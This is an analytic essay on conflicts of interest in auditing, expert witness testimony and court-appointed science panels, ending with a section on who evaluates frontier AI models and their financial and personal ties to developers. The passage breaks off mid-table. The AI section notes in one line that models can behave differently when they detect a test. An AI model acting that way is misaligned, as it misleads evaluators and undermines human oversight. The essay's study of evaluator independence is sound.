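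Since 2019, South Korea has let a company choose its financial auditor for six years, after which the regulator appoints one for the next three. Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, found that this system was associated with better financial reporting. But the company still pays the appointed auditor, and one company's fee rose from 23 million won to 422 million won in a year after the regulator appointed its auditor, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Firms' Divergent Views on the Relaxation of the Periodic Auditor Appointment*. A company that can't refuse its auditor has little power to bargain over the fee, so a regulator that assigns auditors probably has to set the price too, as the economists did in Gujarat.

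### When only a few people can do the work

The Gujarat trial had favourable conditions, few of which exist in a specialist field with half a dozen experts. There were 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, and they offered to take on more plants than the trial had. Any certified firm could take a water sample, and a college could repeat the measurement ten days later with the same equipment. The board could also make plants accept their assigned auditor, because it could close any plant that refused an audit.

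Central payment is the easiest part of the Gujarat design to keep in a small field, because a fund can pay one expert as easily as 40. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) favours paying AI auditors from a central fund too, or having a regulator choose them. But central payment removes only the conflict created by the fee for that one job. If two companies provide most of the work in a field, an expert may go easy on one of them in the hope of a grant or a job later. A cooling-off period would help, but it would shrink the pool of experts further.

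Random assignment stops a company from shopping for a lenient auditor, which does more harm in a large market. Suppose the company knows how lenient each auditor is, and leniency follows a bell curve with no bias on average and a standard deviation of 4 points on the 100-point scale used earlier. The most lenient of 40 auditors will then be about 8.6 points too favourable on average, but the most lenient of three only about 3.4. In a small field, random assignment therefore removes less of this bias, and it is more likely to choose someone who lacks a particular skill. If only one person is qualified, the regulator can still appoint her and prevent the company from dismissing her.

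Repeat checks are harder to keep independent in a small field. If three teams are assigned at random to check each other's work, a team that has just checked a rival has a one in two chance of being checked next by that rival. With 40 teams, the chance is one in 39. Teams that expect to check each other have a reason to be lenient. Gujarat avoided this by using colleges that could not audit the same plants, but a small field may have no separate group of qualified checkers.

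Paying experts for accuracy requires a right answer to check theirs against, or at least a second measurement that is close to one. Two experts may disagree in good faith about whether a drug's benefits justify its risks, and paying them to agree would reward each for guessing what the other will say. If they share a bias, comparing their answers won't reveal it. A second team could still repeat the measurements, such as a laboratory test or a statistical analysis. Repeating a test often takes less expertise than designing one, so a regulator could give that job to outsiders and save its few specialists for questions that need their judgement.

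## Expert witnesses and court-appointed panels

Gujarat took the choice of auditor away from the factories, but courts in the United States, England and other common-law countries usually let the people with the most at stake choose their own experts. A woman who sues a drug company hires a specialist to testify that the drug harmed her, and the company hires another to testify that it didn't.

Courts can tolerate this partly because experts only give evidence, and a judge or jury decides the case. Similarly, the European drug regulator may hear a specialist with disqualifying ties as a witness but keeps him out of its deliberations. The other side's lawyer can also cross-examine an expert about her fees, her past clients and any past writing that contradicts her testimony. In US federal civil cases, a hired expert must disclose before the trial her pay, her publications from the past ten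 years and the cases she has testified in during the past four years.

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a person can qualify as an expert witness through knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. Since December 2023, the rule has explicitly required the side calling the expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the court, rests on enough facts, and comes from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers and whether the field accepts it. The rule doesn't mention money, so a highly paid expert with a sound method can testify.

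An expert's ties therefore normally affect how much weight her testimony gets and rarely keep her out of court, although most US states forbid paying an expert a share of the winnings. The Supreme Court of Canada took a similar approach in *White Burgess v. Abbott and Haliburton* (2015). Shareholders suing their company's former auditors had hired an expert from Grant Thornton, the accounting firm whose work had exposed the alleged problems. The auditors objected that her firm had its own work to defend. The court let her testify, holding that judges should exclude experts who are unable or unwilling to be fair, objective and non-partisan, but that an ordinary employment relationship seldom proves that an expert is either.

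This approach assumes that judges and juries can discount a partisan expert's testimony by about the right amount, which the coin jar experiments give some reason to doubt. It also gives lawyers a reason to look for experts with unusual opinions. CancerNetwork reported the argument that if scientific opinion forms a bell curve, each side will recruit from its own end, and the court will not hear from the majority in the middle.

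### The same files for both sides

Lawyers choose experts who already agree with them, so disagreement between opposing experts doesn't show that working for one side changes an expert's opinion. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and two colleagues tested whether it does by assigning the sides at random. Their 2013 article, *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, reports an experiment with 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists who thought they were doing real consulting work.

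Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes how the experiment was run. The researchers offered experts free training in two standard tests of how dangerous an offender is. In return, the experts agreed to come back a few weeks later and score some case files for $400. When they returned, a retired lawyer met them for 15 minutes. He told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. They all then scored the same three sex offenders, and some scored a fourth. Only four of the experts guessed that the job was an experiment.

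One of the tests, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, requires the expert to judge traits such as lack of remorse. Scores run from 0 to 40, and 30 or more usually counts as psychopathic. On average, the prosecution's experts scored the offenders about three points higher than the defence's did. In 29 percent of all possible pairings of a prosecution expert with a defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher, a gap that ordinary scoring error should produce less than 3 percent of the time.

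An effect size, written *d*, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) reports a *d* of 0.55 to 0.85 for the psychopathy checklist, depending on the offender. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.85 means that a prosecution expert picked at random would give a higher score than a defence expert picked at random about 73 percent of the time, and a *d* of 0.55 means about 65 percent. Without any bias, the figure would be 50 percent. Effect sizes were only 0.14 to 0.42 for the other test, the Static-99R, which relies mostly on facts such as age and past convictions and so left the experts less room to favour a side.

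Both groups earned the same fee, so the difference came from whom the experts thought they were helping, and disclosing the fee would not have revealed it. The experts did not recognise this bias in themselves. Murrie told Pacific Standard that when the researchers sent out the results, public employees thought private practitioners must be the biased ones, and older experts blamed younger ones.

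The experiment had no group working for a neutral client, so it can't show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both. Not every expert showed the bias. The scores were also never used in court, where the prospect of cross-examination might have made the experts more careful. On the other hand, experts in real cases spend far more than 15 minutes with the lawyers who hire them, and often see different material.

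The gap seems to be larger in real cases. Short cites an earlier study by Murrie's group, covering 23 sexual violence trials in Texas, in which psychopathy scores from the two sides' experts differed by *d* = 1.03. Part of the extra gap may come from selection. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Eighteen would work on capital cases for the defence, or for the defence and the court, but not for the prosecution. They were much more opposed to the death penalty than the 140 who would work for anyone. Nobody would work only for the prosecution, so the selection was uneven, at least in this field.

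The best statistical argument for letting each side hire its own expert is that opposing biases can cancel. Suppose two experts from the earlier hypothetical each have a random error of 4 points, and one leans 3 points towards the company while the other leans 3 points away from it. A judge who averages their estimates removes the bias. If their random errors are independent, the average has an expected squared error of 16/2 = 8, compared with 16 for one neutral expert of the same skill.

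The two sides rarely search equally hard for a favourable expert. If a company can pick the most favourable of 40 experts and an injured customer can afford to approach only three, the company's expert will lean about 8.6 points towards the company and the customer's expert about 3.4 points towards the customer, on the same assumptions as for the auditors. The average of their opinions then favours the company by 2.6 points. Many disputes also can't be settled by averaging. A jury deciding whether an implant caused an illness may believe the more likeable witness.

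### Experts chosen by the judge

Under Rule 706, a US federal judge can appoint an expert. She can ask the parties for nominations but may choose anyone who agrees to serve. Either side can question the expert under oath before trial and cross-examine him at trial. In civil cases the parties generally pay, in shares that the judge sets. The parties can still call their own experts, and the judge can tell the jury that the court appointed this one.

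Judges seldom use this power. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging of the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed federal trial judges for a 1993 report. Of the 431 who replied, 86 had appointed an expert under the rule, and over half of those had done it only once. Yet 87 percent thought such experts could help in at least some cases. Cecil told CancerNetwork that when the project began in 1990, he and his colleagues found many more articles recommending court-appointed experts than actual appointments.

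Many judges told Cecil and Willging that they hadn't had a case that needed a court-appointed expert. They saw an appointment as an extraordinary step, to take only when the two sides had failed to explain the evidence. Often a judge realised too late that an expert was needed, with the trial about to start. It was also hard to find a suitable person and get the parties to pay. Judges who had appointed experts reported that the case almost always came out the way the expert advised, so appointing the wrong person may in effect decide the case wrongly.

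Working for the court may not guarantee a neutral view either. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 German psychologists and psychology students the same ambiguous file about suspected child abuse, with a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Participants rated the credibility of the allegation from 0 to 100. The published group results average about 20 for those working for the defence, 27 for the alleged victim's lawyer and 28 for the court. These differences narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants working for the defence put significantly more emphasis on evidence against the allegation than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer. But those working for the court did not differ significantly from either group, so the experiment is only weak evidence about the effect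 of a neutral appointment.

Otzipka and Volbert also had half the participants compare rival explanations in a structured table. It made no significant difference.

### One expert for both sides, or both at once

England changed its rules on expert witnesses in 1999, after a review by the judge Lord Woolf blamed partisan experts for much of the cost and delay in civil cases. An expert's duty to help the court now overrides any obligation to whoever is paying. A judge can also require the parties to use a single joint expert, whom they both instruct and are both liable to pay. If they can't agree on one, the judge can pick from a list they have prepared or find another way to choose.

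The government reviewed the reforms in 2002 and reported that single joint experts had worked well and had probably encouraged earlier settlements and a less hostile atmosphere. It didn't compare the accuracy of joint and opposing experts' evidence, which would be hard because the right answer is usually unknown.

A joint expert suits a question with a fairly standard answer, such as the value of a house. Where specialists disagree, the court hears only one school of thought and may not find out that another exists. English judges are supposed to consider the likely range of opinion before ordering a joint expert. In *Daniels v Walker* (2000), the Court of Appeal also held that a party with good reason to be unhappy with a joint report may be allowed its own expert. Some parties privately hire a second expert to check the joint one, which occupies another specialist and cancels some of the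 savings.

It's unclear how much an expert's duty to the court helps. Short gave 38 people a police interrogation to assess, along with material from the defence. Those who had also read about an expert witness's duties were no less inclined to side with the defence. With so few participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Some Australian courts let each side keep its own expert but have the experts testify together. Lawyers call this concurrent evidence, or "hot-tubbing". The experts first meet without the lawyers and write a joint statement of what they agree and disagree on. At the trial they take the oath together, and the judge goes through the disagreements one at a time. Each expert explains her view, and the others can comment and ask her questions. The lawyers question the experts afterwards.

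When experts testify together, one who exaggerates risks immediate correction by a colleague who understands the subject, whereas a lawyer might miss the error or need days of preparation to expose it. Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal evaluated this method in 2005, and most of its members thought it made evidence clearer and easier to compare, but they were judging their own procedure by their own impressions. The legal scholar Gary Edmond has argued that the method's supporters assume, without much evidence, that scientists become disinterested once lawyers stop questioning them. A confident expert may also outtalk a better-informed one.

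In *Expert Evidence*, the psychologist Kovera describes three studies of whether experts give less partisan opinions when they expect to testify beside an opponent, and of how this arrangement affects jurors and lawyers' hiring. Her group had collected the data but was still analysing it when she wrote.

Concurrent evidence does not increase the supply of experts, and each side still needs at least one willing specialist. Using a single joint expert requires only one specialist, but that person must be acceptable to both sides.

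### Judge Pointer's science panel

By the mid-1990s, thousands of American women were suing the makers of silicone gel breast implants, claiming that silicone had given them diseases of the connective tissue and immune system, such as lupus. Sam Pointer, a federal judge in Alabama, managed the pretrial stage of the federal cases, which eventually numbered more than 27,000. He used Rule 706 to appoint a panel of four scientists and had their testimony recorded on video so that courts around the country could use it. *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001) studies the process for the Federal Judicial Center.

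One of the manufacturers had suggested such a panel in 1994, and Pointer had turned it down. Two years later the women's lawyers asked for one and the manufacturers objected. Judges in New York and Oregon had begun appointing their own experts, and the women's lawyers feared losing a series of local hearings against better-funded opponents. They also trusted Pointer. He granted their request in May 1996.

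He left the search to a selection panel of six, led by the law professor Margaret Berger. The panel looked for active researchers, preferably full professors, in four fields. Candidates could have no significant ties to the litigation, and could not have studied breast implants or taken a public position on whether the implants caused disease. The six held themselves to a similar standard and sold their shares in the companies involved.

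The selection panel searched for six months and spoke with hundreds of scientists. It spent about half its time on conflicts of interest. Many of the scientists it contacted, especially toxicologists, had done research, consulting or expert-witness work for the manufacturers, and they often failed to mention it on the telephone. One man said he had no conflicts but declined to sign the written form. He had testified for a manufacturer six months earlier for a five-figure fee. Other scientists were too busy or wanted nothing to do with courts. All four of the eventual members refused at least once before agreeing.

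In Oregon, Judge Robert Jones had found the local pool of experts even smaller. A prominent rheumatologist there had published a newspaper article saying that implants did not cause connective tissue disease, and most of the state's other rheumatologists had endorsed it, which ruled them out as neutral advisers. Jones put his first cousin, a medical professor, in charge of the search, and the lawyers did not object to him. Jones ended up with a rheumatologist from Seattle and, because he found no suitable toxicologist, a biochemist.

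Pointer's selection panel excluded everyone who had worked on implants, and so gave up a good deal of knowledge. It tried to compensate by choosing strong scientists from neighbouring fields and giving them time to read. One of them, for example, knew the epidemiological studies of breast cancer but had not reviewed those on implants. The four scientists received more than 2,000 documents from the parties and took over two years to finish. An FDA committee could not work like this, because its members typically have only the weeks before a meeting to absorb the evidence.

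The panel reported in November 1998, with a chapter by each member.

| Member | Field | Main conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nancy Kerkvliet | Toxicology | Most animal evidence showed no effect on how common or severe autoimmune disease was |
| Betty Diamond | Immunology | Existing studies, many of them poor, showed no general immune abnormality caused by silicone |
| Barbara Hulka | Epidemiology | No association with connective tissue disease or other autoimmune conditions |
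| Peter Tugwell | Rheumatology | No distinctive pattern of symptoms linked to the implants |

Diana Zuckerman, a researcher trained in epidemiology who sided with the women, told CBS News that the report really said "We don't know". That is fair for only some of the questions. Hulka and two colleagues published the statistical analysis in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2000. Women with implants had 0.80 times other women's risk of a definite connective tissue disease (95 percent confidence interval 0.62 to 1.04), so any increase in risk was probably small. For Sjögren's syndrome, a rarer illness, the interval ran from 0.65 to 3.11, so the data were compatible with anything from a lower risk to a tripled one.

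A plaintiff must show more than a small increase in risk. If implants multiply the risk of a disease by *R*, they cause a fraction (*R* − 1)/*R* of the cases among women who have them. That fraction exceeds one half, the usual "more likely than not" standard in civil cases, only when *R* is above 2. Hulka's intervals ruled out a doubling of risk for most of the diseases. Two other expert reviews from the same period, one in Britain and one at the US Institute of Medicine, reached conclusions similar to the panel's.

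### Peter Tugwell and Bristol-Myers Squibb

The women's lawyers questioned the panel's members under oath in February 1999 and learned that Tugwell had dealings with Bristol-Myers Squibb, one of the defendants. On April 13 they asked Pointer to dissolve the panel and throw out its report. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Breast Implant Panel Accused of Conflict*, the lawyers said Tugwell had asked the company in 1997 to support a rheumatology conference, taken a $750 fee in November 1998 to discuss arthritis drugs at a meeting, and signed an agreement the next month to take part in a study of an arthritis drug at his hospital.

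None of this concerned implants. When Tugwell joined the panel, he disclosed that another manufacturer had given $5,000 towards a conference, but left out a $500 contribution. A biostatistician who helped him with the report was also doing work paid for by a foreign subsidiary of the company. Nobody had checked the biostatistician for conflicts of interest, and the subsidiary wasn't on the list of companies given to Tugwell.

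Bristol-Myers's lawyer called the complaint "ridiculous", according to California Healthline's *Breast Implants*. He pointed out that Tugwell's disclosure form defined a conflict as a significant investment in a manufacturer or a close tie to one. Robert Gordon, the women's lawyer, argued that the contacts and Tugwell's silence about them undermined litigants' trust, and that some women had already settled their cases because of the report. He did not accuse Tugwell or the company of deliberate wrongdoing.

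Pointer refused the request on April 19 and explained why in a written order six days later, which Hooper and colleagues quote at length. He found that the company had not tried to influence Tugwell and that Tugwell's work for the panel was unbiased. Pointer had barred the members from discussing implants with the manufacturers but had deliberately left them free to deal with drug companies on other matters, since the panel was only one part of their professional lives. He therefore considered Tugwell's belief that he could accept work from the company "understandable and reasonable". Most of Tugwell's contacts with the company also came after the panel had published its report.

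The women's lawyers also made the broader argument that so much research money now came from industry that neutral scientists no longer existed. Pointer replied that accepting this would have ruled out a large proportion of academics, perhaps including those best qualified to help the court. He resolved this shared pool dilemma in favour of expertise.

Pointer did say, however, that there was at least an arguable appearance of bias, and that Rule 706 gave the women's lawyers the right to cross-examine Tugwell about it. Tugwell wrote to the judge that he might resign as soon as anyone asked him about the allegations. After a tense adjournment, he answered all the questions. Pointer thus treated his own expert's ties much as courts treat a hired expert's, as a reason for doubt that a jury could weigh.

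The ruling on Tugwell's conduct was sensible given his instructions, but the instructions were poor. The selection panel had told candidates that a past financial relationship with a manufacturer would count as a conflict, yet members already serving could take a manufacturer's money for unrelated work. Under the disclosure form, members had to notify the selection panel of any changes, but that panel had since dissolved. Pointer acknowledged that more detailed instructions would have been better. He blamed a "cultural chasm" between scientists, who judge a study by its content, and lawyers, who ask about the writer's motives.

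It is harder to say whether Tugwell's removal would have changed the findings. The other three members reached compatible conclusions from different evidence, so the case against a link to the main connective tissue diseases didn't depend on him. But he was the only rheumatologist, and his chapter covered the symptoms women reported, which mattered for claims about illnesses that fit no recognised disease. Pointer had invited the selection panel to nominate up to three people in each field, but it decided one was enough. One member told Hooper and colleagues that two per field would have been better. That might have doubled the cost, but a court could then have set aside one expert's work and still had another's in the same field.

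### What the panel cost and changed

The panel cost about $940,000, mostly from public funds. The parties paid about another $1.16 million for lawyers to represent the four scientists, and editing the videos had cost $165,000 by the end of 2000. The total was about $2.3 million, or $84 for each of 27,000 cases. Jones's four advisers in Oregon finished in about four months for $76,000, or more than $1,000 for each of roughly 70 cases. A neutral panel is much easier to afford when many cases depend on the same question.

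The videos were still not ready in March 2001, by which time most of the cases had settled. The written report had more effect. Pointer thought it had removed claims of general illness from the settlement talks and so lowered the amounts women received. Judges in several other cases cited it when excluding testimony that implants caused such illness. One judge kept the panel's findings from a jury, which awarded a woman $10 million. The judge later overturned the verdict for lack of reliable scientific evidence.

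Lawyers' opinions of the panel largely depended on which side its conclusions favored. The manufacturers' lawyers, who had opposed the panel, praised its work, while most of the women's lawyers, who had asked for it, thought it had failed to settle the science. Hooper and colleagues judged the panel's report very high in quality but still recommended such panels only for exceptional cases.

With a single panel, one mistake could also affect all 27,000 cases, whereas if each case had its own experts, some courts would have reached the right answer and others the wrong one. The panel's agreement with the British and Institute of Medicine reviews makes such a mistake less likely here, although all three drew on much of the same research.

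### Experts who change sides

When specialists are scarce, both sides in a lawsuit may want the same one. Before disqualifying an expert who has switched sides, US courts usually require the first client to prove that it reasonably believed it had a confidential relationship with her and that it gave her confidential information relevant to the dispute. In *Koch Refining v. Jennifer L. Boudreau* (1996), a federal appeals court explained that many courts also consider the public interest, including whether parties will be able to find experts with specialised knowledge.

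A court will almost certainly disqualify an expert who is hired by a company, learns its legal strategy and then works for its opponent in the same case. An hour's conversation about published research usually isn't enough to disqualify her. The test for disqualification protects the first client's secrets and doesn't assess the expert's impartiality, so the result is the same whether she changed sides for money or because she studied the evidence and decided that her client was wrong.

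Under a strict rule against changing sides, a company could pay every leading specialist a small retainer, tell each a few secrets, and leave its opponent with no expert to call. In *English Feedlot v. Norden Laboratories* (1993), a federal court in Colorado cited this risk as a reason not to disqualify experts too readily. The two-part test makes the tactic riskier, because a party can block an expert only by giving her real confidential information.

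The English Court of Appeal dealt with the problem in *Harmony Shipping v Saudi Europe Line* (1979). A handwriting expert had told one side that a document was not genuine, and later told the other side the same thing without realising it was the same case. He then refused to do any more work for the second side, but the court held that it could compel him to testify. Lord Denning reasoned that no one owns a witness, and that if they did, a rich litigant could consult every expert in a field and silence those who disagreed with him. The expert still could not disclose the first side's confidential communications.

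American litigants can't rely on this as easily. A judge may cancel an order that would force an expert to give an opinion she wasn't hired to give, and federal rules normally protect the opinions of experts whom the other side has consulted but doesn't plan to call. The rules make an exception for exceptional circumstances in which a party can't practicably get the information elsewhere. Courts have considered applying this exception where one side has hired all the available specialists, but the party asking must show that no other expert would be adequate.

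A similar conflict can extend across a whole large consultancy. In 2021, the English Court of Appeal held that one part of the consultancy Secretariat could not advise against a client while another part was acting as that client's expert in a related dispute. The client's contract promised that there would be no conflict, and the court read that promise as covering the whole group. Under such a promise, an engagement in one office can make hundreds of colleagues unavailable, as it can at the big audit firms.

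Litigants generally don't have to name the experts they consult but don't call, so it is difficult to know how often they hire experts just to deny them to an opponent. A company can also have an ordinary reason for hiring each expert. The implant manufacturers presumably employed toxicologists because they needed their expertise, but Pointer's selection panel still had to rule many of them out.

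## Who evaluates frontier AI models, and their ties to developers

An AI evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave or how well its safeguards work. Testers might ask a model to break into a practice computer network, or try to persuade it to help with an experiment it is supposed to refuse. Developers report many results in system cards, the documents they publish with new models.

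Some evaluations need specialists in the danger being tested. A virologist can judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work, and a security expert can tell a serious attack from one that would fail against a well-defended network. The team also needs someone who understands the model, usually a machine learning researcher, because a low score may mean only that the testers gave the model poor instructions or too little time. Models can also behave differently when they detect a test. The expertise Anthropic expects of outside evaluators includes understanding how evaluations go wrong (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

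Most virologists have never worked for an AI company, so a regulator could probably recruit some without ties. But most people who know how developers train and test frontier models learned it at a developer or with a developer's help. Similarly, when the FDA's consultants looked for substitute advisers, they found several statisticians who had no ties but hardly any pharmacologists who had none.

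No reliable count seems to exist of the people qualified to evaluate frontier models, or of how many have worked for a developer, but the size of individual organisations gives some idea of the field's size. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit, had 35 staff in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the British government's evaluation team as one of the largest in the world.

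*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that the first government institutes concentrated permanent evaluation capacity in a few rich countries. None of the African efforts it examined combined a permanent team, a multi-year mandate and its own computing power, though Kenya's institute had the first two. Regulators in many countries would therefore have to rely on the same few foreign organisations.

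### The funding map

The 2026 paper *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to its evaluator and that evaluator's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 percent were internal and about 166 were external, or roughly two external evaluations per system card. The same outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and some received money from developers they helped to evaluate.

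The outside evaluators' money came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. It was significantly more concentrated than if funders had been matched to evaluators at random. Random matching is a weak baseline, because a foundation worried about AI risk will naturally support several evaluators. The result is good evidence that evaluators depend on few sources, but it doesn't show that any funder influenced a finding.

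Counting evaluations also gives a multiple-choice test that takes an afternoon the same weight as a month-long investigation. Outsiders may therefore have supplied much more or much less than 32 percent of the useful evidence. The map includes only ties that evaluators and funders disclose, so the outside evaluators may be less independent than they appear.

The conflict of interest is most obvious in the 68 percent. Developers' employees often own shares in the company, and a bad result can delay a product they have spent a year on. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* lists this conflict among the main difficulties in deciding who should design the tests, alongside the skills and information required. Developers have more of both than anyone else, which makes their internal tests useful, just as a company's own bookkeeping is. But outsiders need someone else to check those tests.

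### Payment and shares

In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models from inside the company. The evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. They will test models and safeguards, and assess alignment, meaning whether the models pursue the aims their developer intends. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work.

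Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company acknowledged pooled or government funding would be better but said neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and in December 2025 the two companies set up a joint business group to help Accenture's clients adopt Anthropic's models. If Accenture were Anthropic's financial auditor, the SEC's independence rule would probably forbid the joint group.

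Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture could easily meet the second condition, because its annual revenue is about $70 billion. But Enron's fees were less than 1 percent of Arthur Andersen's revenue, and the partners who look after a large client can depend on it far more than their firm does.

Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models deceive people, also charges for its work. It argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in larger, better-established industries. It generally asks for a market-rate fee and refuses any fee that depends on the result. It also refuses grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and recuses staff who have a financial interest in them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026)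 reports that other outside evaluators have proposed common conditions on access, contingent pay and recusal.

Apollo's rules deal with the crudest incentives, since a developer must pay even for a report it dislikes. But the developer can still hire a different evaluator next time. Factories in Gujarat influenced their auditors in the same way, although the auditors were paid regardless of what they reported. An evaluator with a rare skill is less exposed to this pressure, because the developer may have nobody else to hire.

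In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. As a company, it can sell shares to investors, some of whom may also own shares in AI developers. The published parts of its conflict policy cover investments from developers but not from the developers' shareholders.

An evaluator can also own shares in the industry. Epoch AI, a research organisation that builds and runs AI benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, according to Epoch AI's *Support us*. These stocks are part of a diversified portfolio, so a bad score for one developer would barely affect the portfolio's value. But Epoch also studies how fast AI is improving, and convincing evidence of a slowdown could lower the price of all these stocks. The conflict is therefore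 more serious for its research on the whole industry than for its tests of particular models.

### METR's refusal of payment

METR studies whether developers are on course to lose control of their AI systems. Beth Barnes founded it after leaving OpenAI in 2022, and it has since worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR says on its website that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It depends on donations and a small contract with the European Union's AI Office.

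Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR tries to remove conflicts and, in its reports on companies, discloses any that remain. METR applies the policy itself, so it decides whether its own conflicts matter. An FDA adviser with a financial conflict, by contrast, needs the agency's approval to take part.

Developers do give METR free tokens, the units of text they normally charge for when people use their models. METR uses a significant number of them for evaluations, research and engineering. In an earlier fundraising appeal, METR wrote that several developers also gave it free access for research when it wasn't evaluating their models, and cited this as a reason it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Donors could pay for tokens instead, but they can't buy access to a model that a developer hasn't released.

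When METR wrote that appeal, it was open to donations from developers' employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as such donations stayed below half of its funding. It now refuses donations made by frontier AI companies' employees or at their direction. The new rule is sensible, because an employee with valuable shares has much the same interest in a favourable evaluation as the company. It is also expensive for METR, since people who became rich at AI companies and worry about AI risk are among its most likely donors.

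METR's account of what limits its growth has changed too. In its appeal, METR said that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models. To check those arguments, METR needs people who might otherwise work for a developer, so it has to compete with developers' pay. At the time, it said a lack of money was limiting recruitment to some degree, especially as AI companies' salaries were rising sharply.

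In August 2026 Barnes told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed but was limited by the number of suitable people, and that its team would ideally be many times larger. 金融界 reported that METR was offering salaries of up to $503,000 and still struggling to fill posts.

This is the shared pool dilemma with money largely removed. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that public institutes should have programmes to find and pay elite evaluators, because market rates may undervalue their work. Higher pay can move specialists from developers to evaluators, which helps, but training new ones takes longer. Each specialist who moves also brings a tie to their former employer.

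### Past and future employers

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 and announced that he would join METR. He presumably knows things about Anthropic's safety work that no outsider could learn from a system card. He may also have friends there whose work he will be asked to judge.

Benton's published views suggest a bias against AI companies, if any. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that AI companies were on track to impose an unprecedented level of risk on society, and that competition pushed all of them to spend too little on safety. Anthropic could object that he is intellectually biased, much as Biogen might have objected to David Knopman. But people who think developers are handling these risks well have less reason to leave them for an evaluator, so a rule against critics would exclude many of the insiders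 willing to make the move.

Conflicts of interest over future jobs are harder to police, because nobody has to declare where they hope to work. An evaluator who may want to work for a developer has a reason not to embarrass it, but she may also want to impress it by finding a flaw its own staff missed. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, left to co-found Mechanize, a company that builds simulated work environments for training AI. Its natural customers are the developers whose models Epoch tests. There is no sign that this plan affected his work at Epoch, but an outsider could hardly have checked, because people rarely announce when they start thinking about their next job.

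### Family and shared funders

One funder in the field had a family tie to a developer. In 2022 Open Philanthropy, a leading funder of AI safety, recommended about $1.5 million for the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where METR began as a project. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, was married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

The FDA treats shares owned by an adviser's spouse much like the adviser's own. But Karnofsky was not an evaluator, and the grants supported the whole center. The evaluators had this tie only because Karnofsky was married to an executive at one of the companies they tested. A rule strict enough to exclude them for that would leave very few eligible evaluators in a field this small.

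Some funders have also invested in developers. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt also invested. If they still own shares, they would gain from Anthropic's success. However, Tallinn has spent years funding work on the dangers of AI. METR has many other donors, which should limit the influence of any one donor.

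Shared funders may do more harm by making evaluators alike than by biasing them towards developers. Suppose two evaluators each have a random error with a standard deviation of 4 and no bias for or against the developer. If their errors are independent, averaging their estimates cuts the variance from 16 to 8. If they take money from the same foundations, hire from the same circles and use the same methods, their errors may correlate at 0.5. The variance then falls only to 12, so adding the second estimate reduces it by half as much.

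METR also receives money from the AI Security Institute, which is itself an evaluator and METR's partner. This gives neither an obvious reason to favour a developer, but when both reach the same conclusion, their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it would be if they had no connection.

Taking money from developers would reduce this dependence on a few donors but create a more direct conflict of interest. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for the job. If METR can raise the money it needs, as Barnes said, philanthropic support may no longer be too small for the best-known evaluator. Smaller groups funded one project at a time still can't easily promise a specialist several years of work, let alone keep testing a model each time its developer updates it.

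### Access on the developer's terms

Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer depends on it for access. Most outside evaluations have tested models through the kind of interface customers use. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue that such testing is no longer enough, because many risks depend on how developers use and supervise their models internally. Evaluators can study those risks properly only with access to the company's systems, staff and documents.

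Open Philanthropy has warned that outside evaluators already face serious limits on access and that tighter security will make these limits worse. Developers have good reason to be cautious, since stolen model weights or training secrets could help a rival or a criminal. But restricting access for these reasons also lets developers control who can study their models and what those researchers can publish.

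METR's work shows how that control has varied.

| METR's work | What METR relied on | The developer's control over publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
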